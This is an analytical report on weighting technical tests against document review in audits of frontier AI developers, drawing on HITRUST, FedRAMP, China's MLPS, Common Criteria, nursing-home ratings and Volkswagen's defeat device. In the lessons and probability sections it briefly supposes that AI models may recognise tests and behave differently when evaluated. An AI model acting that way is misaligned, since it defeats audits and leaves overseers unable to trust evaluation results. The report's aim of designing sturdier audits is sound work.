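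The minimalist compliance review uses only documents and perhaps interviews with executives, and reviewers run their own tests only in the comprehensive package. The AALs instead start with model tests at AAL-1 and add more evidence about the organisation at higher levels. Each order suits its purpose, since a reviewer can start checking promises by reading them, but an auditor has to run a model to learn what it can do. The two proposals don't give a general rule for whether a deeper audit should give testing a larger or smaller share. Five people worked on both, so the difference probably reflects the two purposes rather than a disagreement about evidence.

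At Larkfield, a server log, which is technical evidence, recorded the time of the Thursday upload. A reviewer using the middle package would have to learn about it from an email or an interview. Employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

### Model, system and governance layers

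Gomez and colleagues consider which parts of a developer an internal audit team should cover. Internal auditors usually work for the company but report to its board, so they can have deeper and more regular access than outsiders, at some cost to their credibility. The study divides their work into three layers:

| Layer | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What it can't show alone |
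|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of filters | Quickly | High | Whether the weights are safe from theft |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly | Low | Whether technical controls work |

The governance layer has the most obvious gap, because a company can document its procedures and still fail to act on known risks. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. Gomez and colleagues recognise similar gaps in the other layers. They describe a combined audit, which is also the most expensive option, as the most resilient because work in one layer can reveal that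 findings in another no longer hold.

These layers define what the auditor examines, and the AALs define how deeply. Neither scheme separates tests from documents. For instance, an audit of a company's dangerous-capability tests belongs to the model layer, but the auditor would also read the methodology and interview the people who ran the tests.

A sample audit plan in the study gives 100 days to capability tests, 100 to safety classifiers and 80 to incident response. The first two cover the model layer, which gets 200 of the 280 days, or about 71%. That share is not the weight given to testing, because days measure effort, the sample includes no governance audit, and each of the three audits uses both tests and documents.

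Fixed weights are also a problem because some findings go out of date faster than others. If Larkfield changes its filter in March, a January test may no longer apply, although findings about its board could hold until the end of the year. A combined score would keep counting the old test at full weight. Brundage and colleagues would instead reassess governance once or twice a year, audit new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. A conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held.

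### Numerical splits and progress since January

None of these three schemes sets a percentage split between automated tests and on-site document review, and neither do the Illinois, California or White House texts. Another frontier AI scheme may set one, but the AALs do not specify a ratio such as 60/40.

Homewood and colleagues describe an alternative method that comes closest to setting a pass mark. A reviewer rates the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, and the company complies if the process reaches its target, often level 3. For forecasts of dangerous capabilities, level 3 would mean that the company makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company must define several levels for each process when only one determines compliance.

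Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute planned pilot audits but was not trying to become the auditor itself. As of early October 2026, AVERI does not appear to have published a completed pilot or a revision of the levels. The proposal's expected timeframe for AAL-2 to become ready has passed, and it is unclear whether anyone has completed an audit at that level.

Some tools that deeper audits need are at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure environment in which an auditor can test a model while both sides protect their secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

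The embedded evaluators that developers promised in September 2026 could provide much of the access required for AAL-2 and AAL-3. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would start with at least three subjects: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned with their intended goals. An AAL-3 audit, however, covers all of the company's activities unless there is a reason to exclude some. An embedded team confined to these three subjects could study them thoroughly and still miss poorly protected model weights or an undisclosed training run elsewhere in the company.

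## Weights and tiers in established certification schemes

Certifiers in other fields have published numerical rules that frontier AI schemes leave unspecified. HITRUST, a US company that certifies information security, gives a point value to each kind of evidence. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme has used a formula with a technical half and a management half. FedRAMP 20x, which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, has set the share of requirements that software must check. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has graded levels but no weights.

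### HITRUST's five point values

For HITRUST's most demanding certificate, the r2, an assessor rates every security requirement at five levels:

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that covers the requirement | 15 |
| Procedure | Steps for carrying out the rule | 20 |
| Implemented | The control in place across the systems under review | 40 |
| Measured | The organisation's own regular checks on the control | 10 |
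| Managed | Action on what those checks find | 15 |

At each level the requirement earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the points. In a scoring guide, HITRUST (2020) works through the example of an academic hospital that has to encrypt its portable devices. The hospital's policy covers every device, so it earns full marks. Its procedures and its actual encryption cover Windows laptops and smartphones but leave out a few Macs, because researchers objected, so each earns 75%. The hospital's software can report which devices are encrypted, but managers lost interest in the reports, which earns 25% for measurement and nothing for management:

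(1 × 15) + (0.75 × 20) + (0.75 × 40) + (0.25 × 10) + (0 × 15) = 62.5

(The guide prints 62.25, but the terms add up to 62.5.)

HITRUST (2024) requires an r2 candidate to average at least 62 in every domain, which is a group of related requirements. The hospital would narrowly pass if all its requirements scored the same as this one. An organisation that never implemented a requirement could earn at most 60 for it, so the weights and the pass mark together almost set a minimum for implementation. But the pass mark applies to a domain's average, so strong scores elsewhere in the domain can make up for one missing control.

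Written policies and procedures carry only 35 points, but an organisation without them can fail a requirement that it carries out perfectly. Under HITRUST's (2023) rubric, unwritten rules that everybody understands and follows can earn 25% of those points, so the organisation would score 3.75 + 5 + 40 = 48.75, below the 62 needed to pass. It could still pass by earning points for measuring and managing the control well.

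An assessor awards the 40 points for implementation according to how much of the required control is in place and how widely. She may judge this by examining documents, watching staff at work or conducting interviews, so the points are not a 40% weight on technical testing. If Larkfield runs its misuse filter on every product, it could earn all 40 points whether the filter blocks 93% of harmful requests or 60%, unless the requirement itself specifies a block rate. The 10 points for measurement reward Larkfield for having a good measurement process, whatever the result.

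HITRUST also allows very small samples. For a control that people carry out as needed, such as Larkfield's release approvals, the assessor must test at least three cases if there are fewer than 50. If the committee approved four of 40 releases too early, a random sample of three would miss all four about 72% of the time. For an automated control, the assessor can test a single case on each system, provided she checks the settings and confirms that the outcome matches them. This makes sense for a rule that forces staff to change their passwords every 90 days, but she would learn almost nothing from one case about a filter that judges each request separately.

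The current weights apply to assessments created since the end of 2019. HITRUST (2019) raised the points for the implementation and management levels and cut those for the other three. It said the new weights better reflect what each level contributes to risk management, and that mature organisations give priority to implementing and operating controls. This is reasonable, but the notice includes no data on whether the new weights predict security breaches better than the old ones. HITRUST (2026) advertises that 99.62% of the environments it certifies are free of breaches. Without the rate for similar uncertified organisations, this figure can't show that certification helps, let alone that implementation should carry 40 points.

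### Lighter tiers and the AI certificate

HITRUST's two lighter certificates, the e1 and i1, score only the Implemented level, according to HITRUST's *PRISMA Maturity Levels*. Policy and procedure therefore count for nothing there, but they make up 35 of the 100 points in the r2. The more expensive certificate gives documentation more weight than the cheaper ones do, contrary to what readers might assume.

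The e1 and i1 pass mark, an average of 83 in each domain, is as demanding as the r2's 62 for a candidate that earns no points for measurement and management. That candidate can score at most 75 on an r2, and 62 is about 83% of 75. The two pass marks are therefore not comparable as raw numbers.

Since 2024 HITRUST has also offered an AI security certificate, with up to 44 additional requirements that address 13 threats. The ai1 version is added to an e1 or i1 certificate and covers implementation alone. The ai2 version is added to an r2 and also covers policy and procedure, with measurement and management optional. Scores on the AI requirements must average at least 83 for the ai1 and 62 for the ai2. A company that fails the underlying certificate cannot get the AI one, however well it scores on the AI requirements. HITRUST reasons that nobody can reliably assure an AI system's security if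 the computers it runs on are insecure.

HITRUST certification would cover only part of what a frontier AI audit examines, because it applies to deployed systems and excludes the function that develops them (HITRUST, 2024). Larkfield could probably get the chatbot it runs for customers certified, since the scheme admits companies that provide AI products. The certificate would cover the chatbot's security, but not how Larkfield trained the model or decided to release it.

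### FedRAMP 20x and the 70% rule

FedRAMP's older process relied on long written descriptions of security controls. Under FedRAMP 20x, a cloud provider instead shows that it achieves a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them in 12 themes.

FedRAMP asked for more automation at the Moderate impact level, which covers more sensitive government data, than at the Low level. For example, one indicator concerns whether a provider has enough staff and money for security. FedRAMP accepted a statement about general budget or staffing numbers at Low, but for the Moderate pilot it wanted automated evidence that security staff take part in common operations. Software would therefore do part of a check that an auditor would normally do by reading a budget and talking to people.

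According to AWS, which sells cloud services to providers going through the process, the Moderate pilot required automated validation of at least 70% of the indicators, or 45 of the 63. The rule limits how a provider may gather evidence but does not weight the results. It also counts every indicator equally, so a provider could automate the 45 easiest and have people check the 18 hardest. A developer audit with a similar rule could meet the 70% threshold by automating checks on passwords and backups while a person judged the dangerous-capability tests by hand.

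FedRAMP (2026) reports that the pilot ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. It was too small and too recent to show whether automated validation makes services safer. The permanent rules, which followed on 24 June 2026, replace the pilots with certification classes, and FedRAMP planned to start with A (Pilot), B (Low) and C (Moderate). FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance mandates no specific numbers or implementations "in most cases", so the 70% looks like a rule for the pilot rather than the current requirement for each class.

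The new rules also cover frequency. For Class A, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) recommend that providers check the state of machine-based resources at least monthly and scan representative samples for vulnerabilities every 14 days. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) makes a FedRAMP independent assessment optional for Class A but requires one every year for Class B. A Class A provider must still meet the assessment terms of whatever other security framework it relies on. Independent scrutiny therefore increases from Class A to Class B without any published change in weights.

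Two of FedRAMP's ideas would transfer well to AI audits. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires assessors to examine the processes behind the results, whether machines or people carry them out, and to judge how effective and complete the automated ones are. Assessors need to look for automated checks that always pass, because such checks are worthless. FedRAMP also classes an out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability, which the provider must find and fix like any software flaw. If Larkfield's records still listed a 97% block rate for a filter that now blocks 93%, Larkfield would have to correct the discrepancy as a defect, and nobody would need to decide whether it belonged under testing or documentary review.

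### China's two halves

China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) sorts information systems into five levels according to how much harm an attack on them would do to citizens, public order or national security. The Standardization Administration of China (中国国家标准化管理委员会) divides each evaluation into preparation, planning, on-site work and reporting. Its 2019 standard, *网络安全等级保护测评要求* (*Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity*), requires evaluators to conduct interviews, inspect documents and settings, and run tests.

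The Ministry of Public Security's 2021 report template turned these findings into a score out of 100. Its formula had a parameter, y, which set how much of the score belonged to the technical side. The default was 0.5:

technical score = 100y − technical deductions

management score = 100(1 − y) − management deductions

Neither score could fall below zero, and the total was their sum. Each failed or half-met item led to a deduction:

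deduction = f × (1 − x) × 100/n

Here n is the number of items that apply to the system, and x is 1 if the system meets the item, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The factor f is 1 for a general item, 2 for an important one and 3 for a critical one.

Suppose 200 items apply. A system loses 10 points (10 × 2 × 0.5) for failing ten important technical items and 5 points (20 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5) for half-meeting 20 general management items. With y at 0.5, the technical score is 40 and the management score is 45, for a total of 85. Raising y to 0.7 changes the two scores to 60 and 25, but the total is still 85.

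The apparent weight doesn't affect the total here, because the deductions don't depend on it. It matters only when one side runs out of points. If the management deductions came to 60, that side would score zero at either value of y, and the total would be 40 with y at 0.5 and 60 with y at 0.7. Usually, the balance between the two sides depends on how many items the scheme lists under each and the importance it assigns them. Raising the technical weight to 70% would therefore leave most systems' scores unchanged.

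The template used the same formula at every level, but higher levels have more requirements. There are 135 general requirements at Level 2 and 211 at Level 3. If all of these apply and no others do, one failed general item lowers the score by about 0.74 points at Level 2 and 0.47 at Level 3. The same fault therefore lowers the score less in the more sensitive system, unless the scheme gives it a higher importance there.

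A separate rule for serious faults did much to correct this. A system received the lowest of four grades if it scored below 70 or had any high-risk finding, whatever its score. The evaluators' association, 中关村信息安全测评联盟, had already issued guidance on what counts as high risk, *网络安全等级保护测评高风险判定指引* (2019). For each example, the guidance lists the systems to which it applies and the measures that could compensate for the fault. A measure can compensate only if there is an argument that it reduces that particular risk, so a good training programme couldn't make up for an open network port. According to the guidance, its examples can't cover everything, and evaluators have to use their own judgement.

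For technical items, evaluators inspect settings and read specifications as well as run tests, and they run those tests during the on-site stage. The two halves of the formula therefore do not correspond to testing and documentary review, and the scheme is not a precedent for a 50/50 split between automated tests and on-site document review.

### Common Criteria's cumulative levels

A vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate for a product, such as a smart card or a firewall, usually chooses one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. DIN, the German standards body, lists their names, which run from "functionally tested" at EAL1 to "formally verified design and tested" at EAL7. Each level adds to or deepens the evidence required below it:

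| Level | Design evidence | Tests | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the security functions | The evaluator's own tests | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design | The vendor's test records, with a sample repeated by the evaluator | Basic |
| EAL4 | Design of each module, plus source code | Broader tests, including of the main subsystems | Slightly above basic |
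| EAL5 | Design in a partly formal notation | Tests down to individual modules | Moderate |
| EAL7 | Mathematical specification and proofs for key parts | All the vendor's tests repeated by the evaluator | High |

Common Criteria does not trade off testing against documentation. The evaluator gives each requirement a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and the product must pass all of them. A vendor with excellent test results but no design documents therefore cannot get an EAL4 certificate.

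As with the AI Assurance Levels, a higher level doesn't by itself mean a safer product. The vendor writes or adopts the security claims that the evaluator checks. A product can therefore earn a high level for a narrow set of claims, so a buyer has to read the claims as well as the level.

The rule against compensation also makes certification at higher levels slow and expensive. One missing document can delay a certificate, even if the evaluator would have learned little from it. An AI audit scheme with this rule would need a short list of requirements, each important enough to justify failing a developer.

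The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What sets the tier | Evidence required | How results combine | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST e1 and i1 | The organisation's choice, often to satisfy customers | Implementation of controls | Average | 83 in each domain |
| HITRUST r2 | The same | Policy, procedure and implementation, with points for measurement and management | Weights of 15, 20, 40, 10 and 15, then an average | 62 in each domain |
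| FedRAMP 20x | The sensitivity of the government data | Key Security Indicators, checked by software and people | No published weighted score | 70% of indicators validated automatically in the Moderate pilot |
| MLPS, 2021 template | The harm an attack would cause | Interviews, inspection and tests | Deductions from 100 | A score of 70 and no high-risk findings |
| Common Criteria | The vendor's choice, often to satisfy buyers | Design documents, tests and vulnerability analysis | Every requirement must pass | All requirements for the level |

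### How nursing homes responded to a published rule

A published rule also tells the organisations under review which points are cheapest to earn. US nursing homes have had one since December 2008, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes, began to give each home between one and five stars. Under the method CMS adopted in July 2022, the calculation has four steps:

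1. Start with the home's stars for health inspections, which inspectors carry out on site.
2. Add a star if the home has five stars for staffing, or take one away if it has one.
3. Do the same with its stars for quality measures, such as how many residents have serious falls.
4. If the home got only one star for inspections, let it gain no more than one star from the other two. The total always stays between one and five.

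A home with three stars for inspections can therefore reach five stars overall, the same as a home with five inspection stars and average marks for everything else. CMS awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, giving five to the best 10% of homes and one to the worst 20%, so homes as a group can't raise their inspection stars, though they can raise the other two ratings.

For years, both depended heavily on what the homes reported about themselves. Katie Thomas of the *New York Times* found in *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014) that the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 37% in 2009 to nearly half by 2013. Because the curve fixed the share of homes at each inspection rating, the increase must have come largely from staffing and quality measures. Some of it could have been real improvement, but Thomas also looked at more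 than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality, and nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures.

Until 2018, nursing homes reported their staff numbers for a two-week period around the annual inspection. CMS then switched to daily payroll data, and Jordan Rau compared the two methods for Kaiser Health News in *'Like a Ghost Town'*. Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%. This doesn't prove that the homes lied, because they may have had more nurses on duty during the weeks they reported.

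*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) provides evidence for that explanation. In a year of the payroll data, staffing rose before and during annual inspections, then fell. The inspectors could have counted every nurse correctly and still misjudged staffing in an ordinary week.

Payroll data can't correct the quality measures, many of which still come from assessments that homes fill in about their own residents. In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (2020), Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry checked these assessments against hospitals' bills to Medicare, which the homes don't control. The researchers found 150,828 falls with major injuries between 2011 and 2015, of which the homes had reported only 57.5%.

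Homes also reported falls unevenly, recording 59.0% of those among white residents and 46.4% of those among non-white residents, so a home with many non-white residents could look safer than it was. The study doesn't show whether homes concealed falls deliberately or kept careless records, but either way, unreported falls make a home look better in the ratings.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Nursing homes gamed reports and the timing of inspections, but a company can also game a laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a test rig. The car ran its emissions controls fully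 during a test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and repeating the same test would have given the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while the third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

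Documentary review had failed too. Manufacturers applying for approval must describe any device that changes how the emissions controls work, and Volkswagen left this one out. It would have passed whether an approval scheme gave 90% of the weight to testing or 90% to the application. The EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would add tests under driving conditions they could not predict.

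### Lessons for audits of AI developers

The nursing-home studies suggest replacing a developer's claims, wherever possible, with records created for another purpose. Payroll data worked better than staffing forms because homes need it to pay people. Larkfield's server log has the same advantage over the minutes, as do its computing bills over the company's own list of models.

An auditor who has to rely on a developer's own statements can use an evidence cap, which limits how much those statements can raise the score. For instance, an internal test report might lower Larkfield's score but not raise it until the auditor has repeated part of the test. CMS similarly starts from the inspection and limits how much the other measures can add, although its limit of two extra stars out of five is generous.

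A developer that knows when an audit will take place can prepare for both the technical testing and the documentary review by tightening its filter and tidying up its release process shortly beforehand. HITRUST guards against last-minute repairs by requiring a new or corrected control to run for 90 days before the assessor tests it. This helps only if the control keeps running after the assessment, so an auditor of AI developers would also want logs from the rest of the year and the right to test without notice.

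The closest equivalent of driving a Volkswagen on the road would be to test Larkfield's filter through ordinary customer accounts, using realistic requests mixed in with other traffic. Comparing this result with the official one is as useful as either result alone. If the filter blocks 93% of harmful requests in the official test and 70% from customer accounts, the auditor knows that something treats the test differently, even if she doesn't yet know what. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised the test, and investigators could eventually find it. But a learned model may come to react to signs of a test without anyone programming it to, so searching the code or the company's emails might turn up nothing.

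Other features of these schemes depend on conditions that AI auditors don't have. CMS rates about 15,000 homes, which is enough to grade on a curve and to notice odd patterns in the data. With twelve frontier developers, the top 10% would be a single company, and it would get five stars even if all twelve were unsafe. Serious falls are common enough that researchers could check homes' reports against hospital bills for 150,828 of them. Nobody can check an audit score for catastrophic risk this way, because that would require many catastrophes to have happened. Developers do have more frequent failures, such as misuse that gets past a filter, and reports of these from customers and victims could partly replace the hospital bills.

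The evidence Common Criteria requires for high assurance is also hard to apply to AI models. At EAL7, a vendor provides a mathematical specification of its product's security functions and evidence that the design matches it. Larkfield could do this for the software that controls access to its model's weights. It has no comparable specification of what the model has learned, so a scheme that copied EAL7 would either fail every developer or implicitly exempt the model.

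Frontier AI schemes also have little reason to copy the numbers. HITRUST justified its 40 points for implementation by describing what mature organisations value, the Chinese template's 0.5 was a default that usually had no effect, and FedRAMP's 70% came from counting methods of checking. None of these numbers came from a study of which split best predicts harm, and all three schemes were designed mainly for information security. If a frontier AI scheme adopts 60/40 and cites these schemes as precedent, the auditor should ask what the 60 measures and how a developer could earn those points without becoming safer.

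## What the theory of evidence says about setting weights

An auditor can use probability theory to calculate the weight for each kind of evidence, based on how well it distinguishes developers with adequate safeguards from those without, instead of choosing the weight by judgement or convention.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if the safeguards are adequate divided by its probability if they are inadequate. If a finding is three times as common at developers with adequate safeguards as at those without, its ratio is 3, and an auditor who sees it should triple her odds that the safeguards are adequate. If she started at even odds (50%), she moves to 3 to 1 (75%). A finding that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should leave her odds unchanged.

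### From likelihood ratios to weights

Suppose an auditor starts with even odds and works with these invented rates:

| Finding | Safeguards adequate | Safeguards inadequate | Ratio if the finding is good | Ratio if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 95% | 30% | 0.95/0.30 = 3.17 | 0.05/0.70 = 0.071 |
| Documents look clean | 90% | 60% | 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 |

Suppose also that the two findings are independent given the truth, meaning that within each group of developers, passing the tests doesn't change the probability of clean documents. The auditor can then multiply the ratios. Two good findings give odds of 3.17 × 1.5 = 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%.

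Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If t is 1 for a pass on tests and 0 for a failure, and d is 1 for clean documents and 0 otherwise, then

log-odds = −4.03 + 3.79t + 1.79d

The weight for testing, 3.79, is ln(44.3), where 44.3 is the ratio for a pass (3.17) divided by the ratio for a failure (0.071). The weight for documentary review, 1.79, is ln(6), where 6 is 1.5 divided by 0.25. A weighted sum of pass/fail results is therefore exactly the right form here, and the weights split about 68:32 in favour of testing.

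The auditor's starting odds affect only the constant. If she had thought that only one developer in five had adequate safeguards, the weights would be the same, but two good findings would raise her estimate to 54% instead of 83%.

Now suppose that developers with inadequate safeguards pass the tests 80% of the time, perhaps because they know what kind of questions to expect or because their models recognise the test. The ratio is now only 1.19 for a pass and 0.25 for a failure. The weight on testing drops to ln(4.75) = 1.56, and the split between testing and documents becomes about 47:53, even though the documents are no more informative than before.

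| Tests | Documents | Chance that safeguards are adequate, if 30% of inadequate ones pass | The same, if 80% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Clean | 83% | 64% |
| Pass | Not clean | 44% | 23% |
| Fail | Clean | 10% | 27% |
| Fail | Not clean | 2% | 6% |

Each test or set of documents therefore needs its own weight, rather than a general weight for testing or documentary review. The auditor's 400 unseen requests, for example, deserve more weight than a public benchmark that Larkfield could have used to tune its filter.

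A large weight doesn't make a pass reassuring, however. Suppose that, in the test of 300 harmful requests, an adequate filter misses one request in a million and an inadequate one misses one in 10,000. Nearly every filter of either kind would pass, so a clean run has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. But a single failure would be about 99 times as likely from the inadequate filter. The weight measures the full difference in evidence between a pass and a fail, so it is ln(101.5) = 4.62, and the split between testing and documents is 72:28. A developer with a clean run and poor documents would score 72 out of 100, although the chance that its filter is adequate would be only about 20%. A scheme that sets weights this way must also derive its pass mark from the same probabilities.

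A weighted average of scores from 0 to 100 is right only if each extra point on a measure shifts the log-odds that a developer is good by the same amount. This is true if good developers' scores and bad developers' scores each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The weight per point is then the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the variance within each group. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 within each group and a gap of 20, each point is worth 20/400 = 0.05. If document scores have a standard deviation of 5 and a gap of 5, each point is worth 5/25 = 0.2. The weights for tests and documents are then split 20:80, the same split that gave them equal influence on a ranking and looked hard to defend on safety grounds. It is defensible if documents separate good developers from bad as well as tests do, but not otherwise.

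### When the two findings share a cause

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that test results and documents are independent. Some developers with poor safeguards prepare thoroughly for audits, which improves both their test results and their paperwork. Suppose that, among developers with inadequate safeguards, 95% of those that pass the tests also have clean documents, compared with 45% of those that fail. Overall, 30% of these developers still pass the tests and 60% still have clean documents, as in the first example, so an auditor who looked at each rate separately would not notice the dependence.

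A pass on the tests alone still brings her probability that the developer is good to 76%. If she then finds clean documents, that probability should drop to 75%, because clean documents are now slightly more common among the bad developers that passed (95%) than among the good ones (90%). After a failed test, clean documents would double her odds that the developer is good.

The same finding should lower the auditor's confidence in one case and raise it in the other, so no fixed weight on documents can be right. She would need either a separate entry for each combination of results or evidence that preparation for the audit could not have affected, such as logs from months when nobody expected an audit.

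### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for decades. They use the term "multi-legged argument" for a case that supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite the safety case for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They describe one kind of two-legged argument in which the first leg concerns the quality of the design process, much like documentary review, and the second concerns direct evaluation of the finished system, much like technical testing.

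Each leg depends on assumptions as well as evidence. A testing leg, for instance, assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose that a leg would leave 10% doubt about the claim even if its assumptions were true, and that there is a 10% chance that they are false. If the assessor gives the leg no credit when its assumptions are false, her total doubt is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19

so her confidence is 81%. Now add a second leg of the same quality. Let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious formula for the remaining doubt is 0.1 × (1 − r) + r, which gives:

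| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81%, the same as with one leg |

In the last row, the assumptions are always false together, so the second leg adds nothing. An AI audit could easily come close to this. Larkfield's threat model may omit a route to harm, and the auditor may use that model both to write test requests and to judge the safety case. Both legs would then miss that route while appearing sound.

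The formula is cautious because it treats two sound legs as no better than one, which caps confidence at 90%. If two sound legs made the claim certain, and their assumptions failed independently, confidence would be 97.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood call that version perhaps unrealistically optimistic. They also consider pairing a testing leg with a mathematical proof, which would make the claim certain if the proof's assumptions held. If each leg independently has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, confidence reaches 98.1%, compared with 81% from the tests alone and 90% from the proof alone. Neither technical testing nor documentary review of a frontier AI developer provides anything like a proof, so the figures in the table are the better guide.

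The formulas also show that more testing is a poor substitute for a second leg once the main remaining doubt is whether the tests are representative. Roughly doubling the number of clean trials would cut the first leg's 10% doubt to 1% and raise confidence from 81% to 89.1%, the same gain as adding a second leg whose assumptions fail independently. But further trials could never raise confidence past 90%, because the 10% chance of unrepresentative tests would remain. Doubling the trials and adding the second leg would raise it to about 98%.

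Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever independent. If an assessor discovers that one set of assumptions was wrong, somebody misunderstood the system, so the assessor should trust the other set less. One remedy is to design the second leg around the known weaknesses of the first. At Larkfield, this might mean searching customer complaints and incident reports for kinds of misuse that the threat model left out.

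### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of a two-legged argument that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. In the testing leg, the system runs thousands of trials without a failure, and an "oracle" decides whether each output was correct. In the verification leg, somebody proves that the program matches its specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong, and an expert who doubts one will probably doubt the other.

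The second leg often helps. In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, though multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%. In another example, adding verification to testing cuts the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

Sometimes the second leg adds almost no confidence. In a third example, a successful verification raises confidence from 59% to 67.02%. Adding 19,921 clean trials then raises it only to 67.03%, although the same trials without the verification would have raised it to 71%.

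Adding a second leg can lower confidence, even when the evidence it adds is favorable. The expert in the fourth example starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean trials alone would raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, which is lower than with the trials alone.

This happens because the expert initially gave the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect. If the specification were correct, the attempted proof would almost certainly have exposed an imperfect system, whereas the model assumes that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. He also expects systems with wrong specifications to be much less reliable.

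Records can also be too good. If Larkfield's were immaculate for all 40 releases, with no late upload or missing signature, an auditor might reasonably suspect that somebody had tidied them. The same applies to test results. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 clean trials lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle becomes a likely explanation for such a long run without a failure. Similarly, an AI grader that marked every response as safe might be broken, and Larkfield's auditor could check by giving it some responses that she knows to be harmful.

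Littlewood and Wright used numerical searches to find their strangest cases, and they concede that some of the beliefs involved look unrealistic. Their pessimistic assumption about wrong specifications also makes such reversals easier to produce. They don't say how often real experts would face one. They found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after verification had raised it, and they suspect that their model rules this out. The examples are therefore a good reason not to award the second kind of evidence a fixed number of points, though they give little reason to skip it.

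### How much testing can prove

For very rare failures, even independent evidence falls short. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer with no prior view of how often a system fails, who then watches it run for a time t₀ without a failure. The probability that it runs for a further time t without one is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

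When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore justify an even bet on the next thousand hours. To make an even bet on a billion hours, the observer would need a billion hours of perfect operation, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three gives a similar answer when counting trials instead of hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission and asked how long a tester should expect to wait for its first failure:

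| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Faster testing helps if the real system receives inputs rarely. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. An emergency shutdown control at an AI developer might receive inputs rarely enough for this to help, but a chatbot's filter receives them constantly.

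Fixing each failure and continuing to test doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini report data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers repaired it as they went. Reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. Common faults appear early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an auditor can't simply add Larkfield's clean trials from before a change to those from after it.

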